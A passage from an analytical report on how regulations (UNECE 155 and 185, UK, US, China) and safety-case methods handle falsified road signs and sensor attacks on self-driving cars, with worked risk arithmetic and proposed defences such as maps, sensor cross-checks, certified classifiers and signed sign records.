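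But the reply depends on the developer choosing to read the standards that way. UL 4600 can connect the other standards only for companies that use it, and it doesn't require those companies to use any of the others. Its assessor must be independent but may work for the developer, and mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Under the proposals in HORIBA MIRA's report, the ISO standards would not be compulsory either, and manufacturers could show by other means that they have dealt with the same risks. That flexibility is sensible while methods are still changing, but it means that if nobody has dealt with the altered sign, the regulator has to notice.

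A developer could satisfy all five standards together and still not know *f*, its car's failure rate at false signs. The simplest remedy is to make one person responsible for the hazard "fails to stop at a junction", whatever its cause. The security team would supply the most effective patterns it can find, and the safety team would measure how the complete car responds to them.

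## UN and national rules on falsified environments

The ISO and UL standards are voluntary, but in much of the world developers can't sell a car without government approval. The two regulations that matter most for false cues come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules also apply in many countries outside Europe. Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity and applies to almost any road vehicle with electronics. Regulation 185, which UNECE's vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026, covers automated driving systems but not driver assistance. Cars like the four in Wang and colleagues' car-park tests therefore fall under Regulation 155 alone, and only in countries that apply it.

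### Regulation 155 and altered signs

A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system. For each vehicle type, it must then assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test the protections. A national approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Its Annex 5 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, and several match attacks that researchers have demonstrated. Entry 4.1 covers forged messages, including satellite navigation and vehicle-to-vehicle messages. Entry 6.1 covers information from an unreliable or untrusted source. Entry 16.3 covers interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", which would include a laser aimed at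 a lidar.

No entry in the list of threats names road signs. Entry 32.1, on physical manipulation of systems, comes closest to covering an altered sign because it includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects. But its example is a magnet used on a gearbox sensor, and the rest of the entry is about adding or replacing hardware in the vehicle.

The annex also lists protections, which fit false cues badly:

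| False cue | Nearest entry | Listed protection | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged satellite position | 4.1 | Verify that messages are authentic and intact | Poor for civilian GPS signals, which carry no proof of origin |
| Laser aimed at a lidar | 16.3 | Security controls on systems with remote access | Poor, because the laser needs no remote connection |
| Placard with a command | 6.1, if a placard counts as a message | Verify that messages are authentic and intact | Poor, because a placard has no signature to verify |
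| Stickers on a stop sign | None, though 32.1 is similar | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | None, because nobody gains access to the car |

The annex suggests a more useful protection under a different threat, the falsification of vehicle data such as mileage. The protection is to correlate data from different sources, as a car does when it compares its camera's output with a stored map. Paragraph 7.3.4 requires a manufacturer to find another appropriate protection if the listed one is not sufficient, so a manufacturer that has identified an altered sign as a risk can't rely on access controls alone.

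Whether the manufacturer has to identify that risk depends on paragraph 7.3.3, which requires it to consider "any other relevant risk" besides the listed threats. The regulation's definitions support including altered signs. A risk is the potential for a threat to exploit a vehicle's vulnerabilities and cause harm, and a vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. A neural network that misses a sign because of a few stickers has such a weakness. Excluding altered signs would be too narrow a reading, because the regulation would then protect a car's computer against a forged radio signal but not against a picture designed to mislead it. However, the regulation doesn't define "cyber threat", so a manufacturer could argue, as a security engineer might under ISO/SAE 21434, that stickers are not a "cyber" threat because nobody has changed any data.

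Even on the wider reading, enforcement is stronger for the listed threats. An authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment isn't exhaustive, and the regulation expressly applies this to a manufacturer that has overlooked a listed threat. If the assessment omits altered signs, however, the authority first has to show that they were relevant. The authority also concentrates its own tests on risks that the assessment rates as high, so it probably won't test a risk that the assessment omits.

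UNECE could settle the question without amending the regulation. Approval authorities share their methods, and if they can't resolve a disagreement, UNECE's working party has to agree on an interpretation that all of them must follow. If that interpretation included altered signs, the duties to monitor attacks on cars in service and to keep data for investigating them would also apply to such signs. For a sticker attack, that data would have to include camera images.

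### Regulation 185 and its global counterpart

The forum adopted the same technical rules under two treaties. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which an approval granted in one participating country is valid in the others. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China, and lets each country decide whether and how to put the regulation into national law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reproduces the session report, which records 12 parties voting for the global regulation, including the United States and China, and three abstaining.

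A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, a set of company procedures for managing safety from development until the vehicles leave service. It must also submit a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and road tests. After launch, it must monitor its vehicles, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

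If a regulation prescribed a fixed set of altered signs for testing, developers could train their software on those signs and still leave it vulnerable to others. But without a prescribed test, false signs may be considered only if the manufacturer includes them in the safety case or an assessor asks about them.

The requirements for driving behaviour are broad. *UN automated driving regulation*, by the British law firm Shoosmiths, says that systems must respond appropriately to normal, critical and failure scenarios, comply with traffic rules and avoid collisions. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the American law firm Sidley, quotes the draft that UNECE's working party approved in January 2026: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The draft also requires the system to detect and respond to objects and events relevant to driving. These duties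 apply whatever causes a failure, for example whether rust or a sticker keeps the camera from recognising a stop sign, so they avoid the gap between the ISO standards on safety and security.

Local law determines what the duty to obey traffic rules requires at a false sign. Florida's traffic code, for instance, bars enforcement when a sign is out of position or not "sufficiently legible to be seen by an ordinarily observant person". Stickers that mislead only cameras leave the sign legible, so a car that fails to obey it has broken the law. If a stop sign is lying on the ground, as it was in Hillsborough County, the code would excuse a driver who failed to stop, and cross traffic would rely on the separate duty to avoid collisions. A forged stop sign has no legal force, but stopping for it usually breaks no rule. The duty to obey traffic rules is therefore most useful against cues that deceive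 only machines.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal analysis published before the final vote, reports that the rules also require an ADS to have cybersecurity and software-update capabilities. It predicts that regulators will audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Researchers have published sticker attacks for about ten years, so a developer can hardly call an altered stop sign unforeseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the exact pattern.

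UNECE could make these requirements more specific if authorities apply them inconsistently. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group that drafted the rules has asked to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029.

### When Regulation 185 takes effect

Reports from the summer of 2026 gave conflicting dates for when the rules would enter into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that they were expected to do so in about a month, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) repeated that estimate on 8 July. François Guichard, the working party's secretary, gave the date as January 2027 in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

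The treaty notice supports Guichard. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the parties on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. The Korea Herald reports that there are 62 parties, so 13 objections would block the regulation. That seems unlikely, since more than half the parties voted, all in favour. A party may accept the regulation but give notice that it won't apply it from the date it enters into force.

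The official guidance may arrive later than the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date, so authorities could spend about two months handling applications without an agreed version. The guidance adds no new obligations, but its explanations will matter a great deal because the requirements are so general.

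### Instructions from police and road workers

According to the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, an automated driving system (ADS) must have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from "road-safety agents", such as police officers directing traffic. These instructions may come by lights, sirens, audio messages, written signs or a message on a light bar. The guidance's examples are instructions to pull over, give way, stop after a collision, move out of the way, avoid a particular road and not overtake.

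The ADS doesn't have to carry out every instruction by itself. Remote staff may intervene, the agent may drive the car, or the system may hand control to a person in the car whose role is to take over. A later proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, would accept switching off the ADS to allow one of these alternatives.

Written signs are on the list, so a car can't ignore all the text in view. But the summaries of the draft don't mention a duty to check that the person holding the sign is really an officer.

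A car's duty to respond to agents seems to require some check, because the car has to distinguish them from other people. A car that obeyed any placard would also fall short of a competent driver. But the comparison with a human driver also limits how much proof a car can require. Drivers obey a uniformed person standing beside a patrol car without asking for identification, and a car that insisted on proof would often hold up real officers.

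*When Stopping Fails* implies that the car should demand more evidence for riskier instructions. Moving out of the way may mean crossing a solid line or entering a junction against a red light, and allowing a stranger to drive gives that person control of the car, possibly with a passenger inside. For both instructions, the guidance could reasonably require confirmation by remote staff as well as a recognisable agent. The school-bus error in Austin showed that remote confirmation isn't enough alone, so the car should still refuse to drive into people or traffic it can detect.

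Forged closure notices could also obstruct a whole fleet, and officials would then have to weigh the need for cars to obey closure notices against the disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a separate draft on unreasonable disruption of traffic, published on the same day as the draft on agents.

### What a competent and careful driver would do

Regulation 185 requires an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than a comparison with all drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or reading their phones. The draft guidance lets the manufacturer choose the method but requires an explanation of it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* reports that manufacturers may combine several approaches and that none is presumed better than the others.

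A British proposal from May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, names two kinds of approach. One uses a reference driver, so an assessor could ask what a good driver would have done in the same situation. The other is based on behaviour, so the assessor could check the ADS against a list of things good drivers do. The draft also allows data on populations of drivers, provided the manufacturer selects and interprets them appropriately.

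The choice between a reference-driver standard and a behaviour-based test matters when a stop sign has stickers that mislead only machines. A reference driver would read the sign and stop, so an automated driving system (ADS) that drives through clearly fails that standard. A behaviour-based test would include stopping at stop signs, but the ADS could pass if every sign in the test was unaltered.

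Population data can hide the problem completely. Suppose good human drivers fail to stop at 1 stop sign in 1,000. An ADS fails at 1 clean sign in 10,000 and at every sign with a certain sticker pattern, which is on 1 sign in 100,000. Over 100,000 approaches, the ADS misses about 11 stops and the human drivers about 100, so the ADS looks roughly nine times as good, even though it is a thousand times as likely as they are to miss the stop at a sign with the stickers.

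There is a reasonable case for judging an ADS by its average performance. An ADS doesn't drink or fall asleep, and it may save many lives even if it sometimes fails where any person would succeed. Requiring it to match people in every situation could keep a safer system off the road. I think this argument is right for rare accidental cues, such as an odd pattern of rust.

Average risk is a less useful measure for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose a busy junction where the average no longer describes the risk. The people who cross that junction also bear the danger, while road users everywhere get the benefits. An assessor should therefore compare the ADS with a competent driver at the altered sign itself, at least for attacks that researchers have already published or the developer could find by testing. Regulation 185 allows this, since it also requires the safety case to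 show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. A developer who knows that a cheap sticker can mislead its cars and does nothing about it would struggle to show that.

The human standard can also be too low. If someone has stolen a stop sign, a competent driver who is new to the area may drive through the junction, but an ADS may still have the sign on its map. The words "at least" make the human driver's performance a minimum, and the duty to avoid unreasonable risk can require the car to use information that a person wouldn't have.

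### Britain, the United States and China

Britain put a similar standard into law before the UN did. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer overall. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

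Failing to stop at a legible stop sign would count towards that risk, even if the sign had stickers on it. But "acceptably low" again permits averaging over all the signs the car encounters, so the test's effect depends heavily on how officials apply it. The Act also allows ministers to require traffic authorities to supply information about their traffic regulations. If that information became complete and current, a car could use it to check whether a stop sign or speed limit was genuine.

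Before Parliament passed the Act, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland consulted on several possible standards. The Scottish Law Commission lists three in its report: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through fault, and safer than the average driver. When each altered sign is considered separately, a missed stop counts against the car under the first standard, but under the second only if a crash follows. The third standard is the weakest because good performance elsewhere can offset the missed stop. The report also records the view that all three standards were too low, and discusses how fairly risk is distributed.

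The United States has no comparable federal approval. As Sidley explains, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, and as of March 2026 none of those standards regulated ADS performance as such. NHTSA asked for views on the draft global regulation and its possible effect on domestic policy in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The American vote for the regulation in June did not change American law. Under the 1998 agreement, each party is expected to start a national process, and a party that decides it can't adopt the rules must tell the forum why.

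Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its own regulations. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a flexible safety case doesn't meet that requirement. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and is meant to replace the current state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

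NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency opened a consultation on 31 July 2026, scheduled to last a year, and that the guidance may include chapters on safety management systems and interactions with emergency responders. A British authority can ask about false signs before it authorises a vehicle, while NHTSA mostly acts after problems appear on the road, as it did with Waymo and the school buses. The American approach lets companies start and improve services faster, but other road users may encounter a weakness before a regulator does.

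China, which also supported the global regulation, has chosen a binding national standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new types of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. If the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a Chinese method with 398 criteria for checking whether an ADS obeys the same traffic rules as human drivers. Altered signs would be fairly simple to add, because the expected behaviour at a legible stop sign is already clear.

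### What companies have to report

Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer must report the results of its security monitoring to the approval authority at least once a year, including relevant information on new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work. If the authority doesn't regard stickers on signs as a cyber threat, the manufacturer can leave them out of these reports.

The reporting duties for ADS are broader. The draft that Sidley describes would require manufacturers to monitor their systems, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. A robotaxi that drives through a stop sign should count as such an occurrence even if nobody is hurt and the cause is unknown.

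Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would also widen one category of cybersecurity reports. The earlier wording covered a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the car's computers, that an attacker had compromised. The new wording covers any cybersecurity threat identified to such a unit, so manufacturers would report threats even if no attack had succeeded. A published sticker pattern that made a manufacturer's sign recogniser misread signs might qualify, although the manufacturer could again argue that the pattern threatens the recogniser's output and not the computer.

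Another proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require a root-cause analysis of collisions during a manufacturer's road tests before approval. If the automated driving system helped cause a collision, the manufacturer would have to show how it had dealt with the causes. If a car crashed after missing a sign altered with stickers, blaming the person who put them up shouldn't be enough, because the car's failure to recognise the sign also contributed.

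In the United States, an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021 required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. It didn't cover a missed stop sign that led to no crash. The school-bus violations in Waymo's recall also caused no collisions, but police issued citations for some. If a car misses a stop sign that isn't on its map, even the company may not notice.

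## A safety argument that survives a false sign

Suppose a robotaxi is driving down a side street at 50 km/h towards a busier road. The junction is supposed to have a stop sign, and a building on the corner hides most of the cross street. The developer wants to claim that the car gives way there even if the sign is missing, altered or forged.

The claim is that the car gives way, so a car that misses the sign but still waits for a crossing cyclist has met it. Hawkins and colleagues define a hazardous scenario by what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it takes. They leave out the system's beliefs, because a wrong belief is only a possible cause of the scenario. Here, the scenario is that the car reaches the junction while a cyclist is crossing, and drives on. A stolen sign, a sticker and a broken camera are all possible causes of this scenario, which makes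 it harder for the safety and security teams to pass responsibility for it back and forth.

A forged sign is dangerous when it falsely indicates that the car has priority, such as a "priority road" sign put up in place of a stop sign. A forged stop sign doesn't undermine the claim, because a car that stops for it has given way, but the developer needs a separate claim about needless stops.

### The argument in outline

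Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the London safety consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for arguing that autonomous systems with machine-learning components are safe. They record the "defeaters" of each claim, or reasons to doubt it. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a test in which the car drove into a junction in front of a cyclist. An undercutting defeater, such as the discovery that every sign used in the test was clean, weakens the support for a claim that may still be true.

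| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Objection that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map shows that the car must give way here | Checks of the map against the street | The car knows where it is, and the sign is older than the last update | The city put the sign up last week |
| When sources disagree about priority, the car acts on the more cautious one | Track tests with removed, altered and forged signs | At least one source is right | All the sources are wrong in the same way |
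| Without positive evidence of priority, the car approaches slowly enough to stop | Speed records and braking tests | The view along the cross street is as measured | A parked lorry has shortened the view |
| The car detects crossing traffic and waits | Detection rates by distance and type of road user | Nobody is hiding road users from the sensors | A laser hides a pedestrian from the lidar |
| The operator corrects a false sign before many cars meet it | Drills with staged false signs | Some cars record that something is wrong | Every car misses the sign and records nothing unusual |

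The templates also require a "side claim" that explains why the sub-claims together support the top one. In this argument, the side claim, which is the hardest part to support, is that no single cause will defeat several of these protections at once.

### The stored map

The map protects well against false signs at junctions the operator has already surveyed. Bloomfield and colleagues cite evidence that an object detector called YOLOv3 found at least 87 percent of traffic lights by itself. A system that also used satellite positions and a map of the lights found every light when tested, though the study gave little detail about the test conditions.

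The map fails when it is out of date. Suppose a city adds stop signs at 1 percent of its junctions each year. If the operator takes 30 days to record a new sign, about 8 junctions in 10,000 have a sign that the map lacks. If the operator takes one day, the figure falls to about 3 in 100,000. These invented figures are averages, so they understate the risk from an attacker who looks for junctions where the city has just put up a sign.

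The map also supplies the wrong rule if a forged satellite signal or altered lidar returns give the car the wrong position. Bloomfield and colleagues write that a sensor and the check on it can fail together, for example when both depend on an external system such as GPS.

### Agreement between sensors and over time

When a camera detects a sign, a lidar can check whether a flat object of the right size stands beside the road. Independent sensors combined by majority vote can miss far fewer objects than any one of them alone. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that five such sensors, each detecting 90 percent of objects, would together detect 99.1 percent.

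The calculation is very sensitive to shared failures. If half of each sensor's misses happen to all five at once, the majority misses about 5 percent of objects instead of 0.9 percent. Adding more sensors of the same kind would barely help, because the shared misses would remain.

An attacker can sometimes fool several sensors with a single object. In 2021 Yulong Cao and colleagues designed solid objects whose shapes made driving software miss them in both camera images and lidar scans. This worked because an object's shape affects both how it looks in the camera image and where the lidar's laser pulses land. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, and in simulation the car hit the object every time. The researchers also 3D-printed objects and recorded them with real sensors. The attacks targeted obstacle detection, so the result applies more to detecting crossing traffic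 than to reading a stop sign.

Some detectors blend camera and lidar data inside one neural network instead of comparing two separate results. Zhiyuan Cheng and colleagues have shown that a pattern aimed only at the camera can mislead several such detectors, even though the lidar data is intact. If one sensor is meant to check another, the software should produce a separate result from each and compare them for disagreement before combining them.

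Safety guidance differs on how separate a check has to be. Hawkins and colleagues say a runtime monitor, which checks the system while it drives, should be independent of the parts it monitors but may take the same inputs. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a sensor and its monitor may fail together if they rely on similar input data. This warning matters more for false signs, because two programs given the same picture can make the same mistake. A monitor that looks for abnormal outputs won't help much either, because "no sign here" is a normal output at most places on the road.

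Bloomfield and colleagues describe another way to combine sensors, in which the car keeps a model of its surroundings and predicts what each sensor should report next. If the readings from one group of sensors differ from the prediction, the software can treat those readings as suspect. If most readings differ, the surroundings have probably changed. A mapped stop sign that vanishes from the cameras while everything else matches would therefore be suspicious. The method would not detect a missing sign that was never on the map, because the car would not have predicted seeing it.

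With more time, the car has more chances to detect a sign. In another test that the templates cite, a system detected every red light within 1.6 seconds from at least 80 metres away. Waiting for a sign to persist before acting on it filters out a stop sign that appears on a screen for half a second, but it does nothing against a poster that stays on the wall and could delay the car's response to a real sign that emerges from behind a lorry. A sensible rule is to accept a restriction quickly and require more evidence before cancelling it. Sign memory works this way, although it also helps attacks that make false signs appear.

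### Slowing down and looking for traffic

The strongest protection at this junction is for the car to treat the absence of a sign as no evidence that it has priority. It then approaches slowly unless something else, such as a map entry or the back of an octagonal sign facing the cross street, shows that traffic on the other road must stop.

At 50 km/h the robotaxi needs about 21 metres to stop, assuming it takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Suppose the building hides the cross street until the car is 10 metres from the path of crossing traffic. If the car first sees a cyclist from that point, it will still be doing about 44 km/h when it reaches the cyclist's path. To stop within those 10 metres, it must already have slowed to about 32 km/h.

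The robotaxi also has to see far enough sideways. At 32 km/h, it takes about 1.9 seconds to cover those 10 metres, plus the 2-metre width of the other vehicle's path and the robotaxi's own 5-metre length. Another car at 50 km/h covers about 27 metres in that time. If the robotaxi can't see that far along the cross street, it has to slow further and edge forward until it can.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest something similar for an object that could be either a bicycle or a pedestrian. The software keeps both possibilities open, and the car's actions must be acceptably safe under either. At the junction, the car either has priority or must give way, and a slow approach is safe in both cases. They also propose capping a car's speed when it fails to detect an expected traffic light.

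Hawkins and colleagues describe a way to build this into the design. A "reduced operating domain" is a set of tighter limits that applies under stated conditions, such as a low maximum speed after the long-range sensors fail. Here the limits would apply when the car lacks positive evidence about priority. The delay may be small. If the car lacks that evidence at one junction in 50 and slowing down adds four seconds, a trip through 50 junctions takes about four seconds longer on average.

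This protection fails if the car doesn't detect the crossing traffic. Sato and colleagues' experiments showed that a roadside laser can hide a pedestrian from a lidar, so cameras and radar must also be able to make the car stop. Even without an attacker, glare and heavy rain can impair both sign reading and traffic detection. A slow approach only helps if the car can still brake when something appears, and it doesn't warn a motorcyclist on the main road that the car is about to pull out.

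### Recognition models with a guarantee

Ordinary robustness tests show that a model resists the patterns somebody tried. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer. In randomised smoothing, one of the best-known methods, software adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies every noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the answer can't change if the alteration is smaller than

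R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p* is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The software estimates *p* from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, R is about 1.16. A sticker that changes 5 percent of the numbers in a 128-by-128-pixel colour picture by 0.5 each has a size of about 24.8, more than 20 times the limit. The guarantee holds for faint changes spread over a picture, but it doesn't cover a sticker this large.

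Other methods certify against stickers directly. In one by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, a network classifies narrow vertical bands of the picture separately, and each band's label counts as one vote. If the picture is 128 pixels wide and there are 128 overlapping bands, each 16 pixels wide, a sticker 20 pixels wide can touch at most 35 of them. If "stop" leads the next label by 80 votes, 100 to 20, the sticker can't reverse the result, because changing 35 votes can close a gap of at most 70. A sticker 30 pixels wide can touch 45 bands and close a gap of 90, so the guarantee no longer holds.

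A developer could cite such a certificate as evidence for a sub-claim about small stickers, provided the claim states the limit. The certificate doesn't cover several stickers spread across the sign unless the proof allows for them. It also covers only how the classifier labels a cropped picture, not whether the car finds the sign in the scene, and no classifier certificate helps if the sign is missing.

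Bloomfield and colleagues describe a less demanding check that measures how stable an answer is. The software alters the features that influenced the answer most and counts how often the answer stays the same. If only 60 of 100 altered pictures still produce "speed limit", the car could treat the reading as unreliable and slow down. A high count doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, since an attacker can design a pattern whose wrong answer is also stable. The templates also include the opposite danger, that someone could deliberately push such a confidence measure out of its permitted range and force cars into a degraded mode. A picture that did this to every passing robotaxi could cause a traffic jam.

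### Signs with a digital signature

A highway authority could publish a record of each sign's type, position and period of validity, with a digital signature that cars can check. A forged sign would have no matching record, while the record of a stolen or altered sign would remain. This would give the car the same protection as a map, but the information would come from the body responsible for the sign, possibly on the day the sign goes up.

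The signature proves who issued a record and that nobody has changed it, but a record containing a clerk's error would still have a valid signature. The record has to include the place and the time, or somebody could copy a genuine message from one junction and replay it at another. An attacker might also block the connection, so the car must treat a missing record as cautiously as a missing sign.

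Some signs will also remain unsigned, because temporary signs and police instructions will often have no digital record. If a car accepts any unsigned sign that looks right, the signatures stop very few forgeries. A partial remedy is to let unsigned signs make the car more cautious, but require a valid record for any sign that gives it priority. The forged "priority road" sign at our junction would then have no effect, but the car would still respond to a forged "road closed" sign.

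### Reports from the rest of the fleet

If one car records that a mapped stop sign has vanished, the operator can warn every other car. Suppose an altered sign makes cars fail to give way on half their passes, 20 of the operator's cars pass it each day, and the city takes ten days to fix it. Without a warning, there would be about 100 failures. If 30 percent of passes produce a report and the operator warns the other cars after the third report, the warning comes after about ten passes on average, with about five failures.

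Acting on the first report would cut the average to fewer than two failures, but it would let a single mistaken report or prank change the behaviour of the whole fleet. The operator can instead scale the response to the evidence, having cars slow down at that junction after one report and sending someone to look after three. If the cars sent every disagreement to remote staff, an attacker with enough stickers might overload the staff, much as the San Francisco power cut did.

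No car will report a missing sign that was never on the map unless a near miss or hard stop draws attention to the junction. Fleet reporting also can't protect the first car to arrive, so it does little against someone who plans a single crash.

### One in a billion, under favourable assumptions

Two of these protections are enough to show how the arithmetic works. Suppose a false cue occurs in 1 of 100,000 approaches. The stored map fails to supply the right rule in 1 of 100 of those cases, and the slow approach with traffic detection fails in 1 of 100. All these numbers are invented. If the two protections fail independently, the risk per approach is

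1/100,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion

For a fleet that makes a million approaches a week, that is about one failure in 19 years.

Now suppose that one in ten map failures also disables the slow approach. A wrong position estimate could do this, because a car that believes it is on the main road finds a map entry giving it priority and doesn't slow down. When the map fails, the slow approach then fails with probability

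0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

instead of 0.01. The overall risk rises to about 11 in a billion, and the same fleet would have a failure roughly every 21 months. Neither protection needs to look worse in its own tests. The slow approach could still have passed 99 of 100 tests run with a working map, so testing each protection separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

Testing the map and the slow approach together could show whether they fail independently or through a shared cause. In 10,000 approaches with false cues, the map should fail about 100 times. The slow approach should also fail in about one of those cases if the failures are independent, and in about 11 with the shared cause. A fleet would need a billion approaches on public roads to meet 10,000 false cues, so the developer has to stage them on a track or in a simulator. How far the result can be trusted depends on the range of false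 cues in the test.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 100 is demanding. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that one plausible claim for the technology of 2021 would be 60 percent confidence that a system correctly identifies 95 percent of the traffic lights in the Spanish city of Vitoria. Recognisers have improved since then. But to support a failure rate below 1 in 100 with 95 percent confidence, a developer needs about 300 tests in a row without a failure, and driving past the same sticker 300 times wouldn't count as 300 different tests.

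### Why the attacker's risk is a different number

At a junction where an attacker has altered the sign, the false cue is present on every approach, so its probability is 1 instead of 1 in 100,000. This raises the risk per approach from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10,000, or to about 1 in 900 with the shared cause.

Those figures are still too low, because the two values of 1 in 100 are averages over accidental cues. An attacker can choose a corner with a poor view, or a junction whose sign isn't on the map yet, so the map fails every time. He can also test sticker patterns in advance. If he tries 50, and each has an independent 1-in-100 chance of fooling the recogniser, he has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one that works, which he can then use at any junction he likes.

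Nobody has a sound basis for estimating how often attacks happen, so a developer can't rely on such an estimate to fix the calculation. Recorded attacks so far have mostly involved traffic cones and pranks, and the rate could change suddenly if someone published a working attack pattern or if people developed a grievance against one company.

The argument about attackers therefore has to take a different form. The developer can state limits and argue about the worst case within them instead of multiplying frequencies. For example, the developer could claim that the car gives way at every junction in its operational design domain whatever anyone does to the sign, provided that the car's estimate of its position is correct and at least one type of sensor can detect the crossing traffic. Testers who know the software and can choose the junction would provide evidence by trying to make the car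 fail. The claim doesn't cover an attack that also shifts the position estimate or hides the cyclist from every sensor, so the developer has to say how hard that combination would be and what the car would do. This argument doesn't produce a single risk figure, but a newly published sticker pattern wouldn't make it false.

### How published frameworks treat the environment

York's SACE guidance gives the environment the most attention. Its first stage is a separate argument, with its own evidence, that the developers have described the operating context completely and correctly. Later, Hawkins and colleagues compare the real state of the surroundings with the system's representation of them, for each decision the system can make. Their example is a robot that doesn't detect an object in its path and carries on, and a robotaxi that doesn't detect a stop sign is in much the same position. They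 also suggest that analysts looking for failures use the prompt "Erroneous but Credible", meaning information that is wrong but believable, which describes a forged sign well.

The guidance doesn't discuss deliberate tampering, so a team could follow it and consider only signs that are wrong by accident. It also covers only work before deployment, and only one system at a time, so fleet reports would have to come from another part of the safety case.

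Bloomfield and colleagues rely more on checks made while the system is running. Their "guards" monitor the surroundings for unfamiliar conditions, the model for signs of stress, and its outputs for forbidden values. These checks work better for fog or an unusual street than for a forged sign, which can look familiar. Their templates list an undefined or inappropriate adversarial threat model as an important objection to the monitoring argument, but place security outside their scope.

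Adelard also took part in TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on gaps in the assurance of autonomous road vehicles. Its technical notes, published in 2020, cover defence in depth and diversity, and include a separate note on security-informed safety analysis, which looks for attacks that could make a safety argument false. For the junction, that would mean asking how somebody could make each assumption in the table above untrue. This seems the right way to fill the gap in the templates.

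The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework addresses the environment through the operational design domain in its top claim and through limits on where the cars go. Wagner and Carlan mention routes that avoid school zones, cycle lanes and densely populated areas. The framework is strong on monitoring after launch, but it doesn't yet cover security. Wagner and Carlan contrast it with the British organisation Zenzic's framework for automated vehicle trials, which has a separate line of argument for security threats, including those that involve physical access.

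Wagner and Carlan also outline the safety cases that Waymo and Aurora made public in 2023. Waymo's top goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, and it sorts hazards into architectural, behavioural and operational ones. Its argument has three layers: a "performant, secure, and robust" hardware platform, safe and responsible driving behaviour, and safe deployment and operations. "Secure" describes the hardware here, but stickers on a stop sign change how the car drives without affecting its hardware, so an attacker's sign has no obvious place in that outline.

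Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, comes closer with its claim that the vehicle is "resilient to reasonably foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events". A falsified sign could count as either, but neither term fits well, because the person who alters the sign isn't using the vehicle, and an alteration the developer could have prepared for is hardly unavoidable. Neither company mentions falsified surroundings in its top-level claims. Their more detailed claims may cover them, but an outsider can't tell from the headings whether anyone has tested a vehicle on an altered sign.

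### Two views of the risk that remains

Some risk will remain whatever the developer does. In Zenzic's framework, the safety argument is that this remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a test from British safety law that normally requires a developer to add a protection unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In the invented city above, daily map updates would cut the number of junctions with unmapped signs to a thirtieth. If the updates cost little, the developer should make them even if it hasn't shown that an attack is likely.

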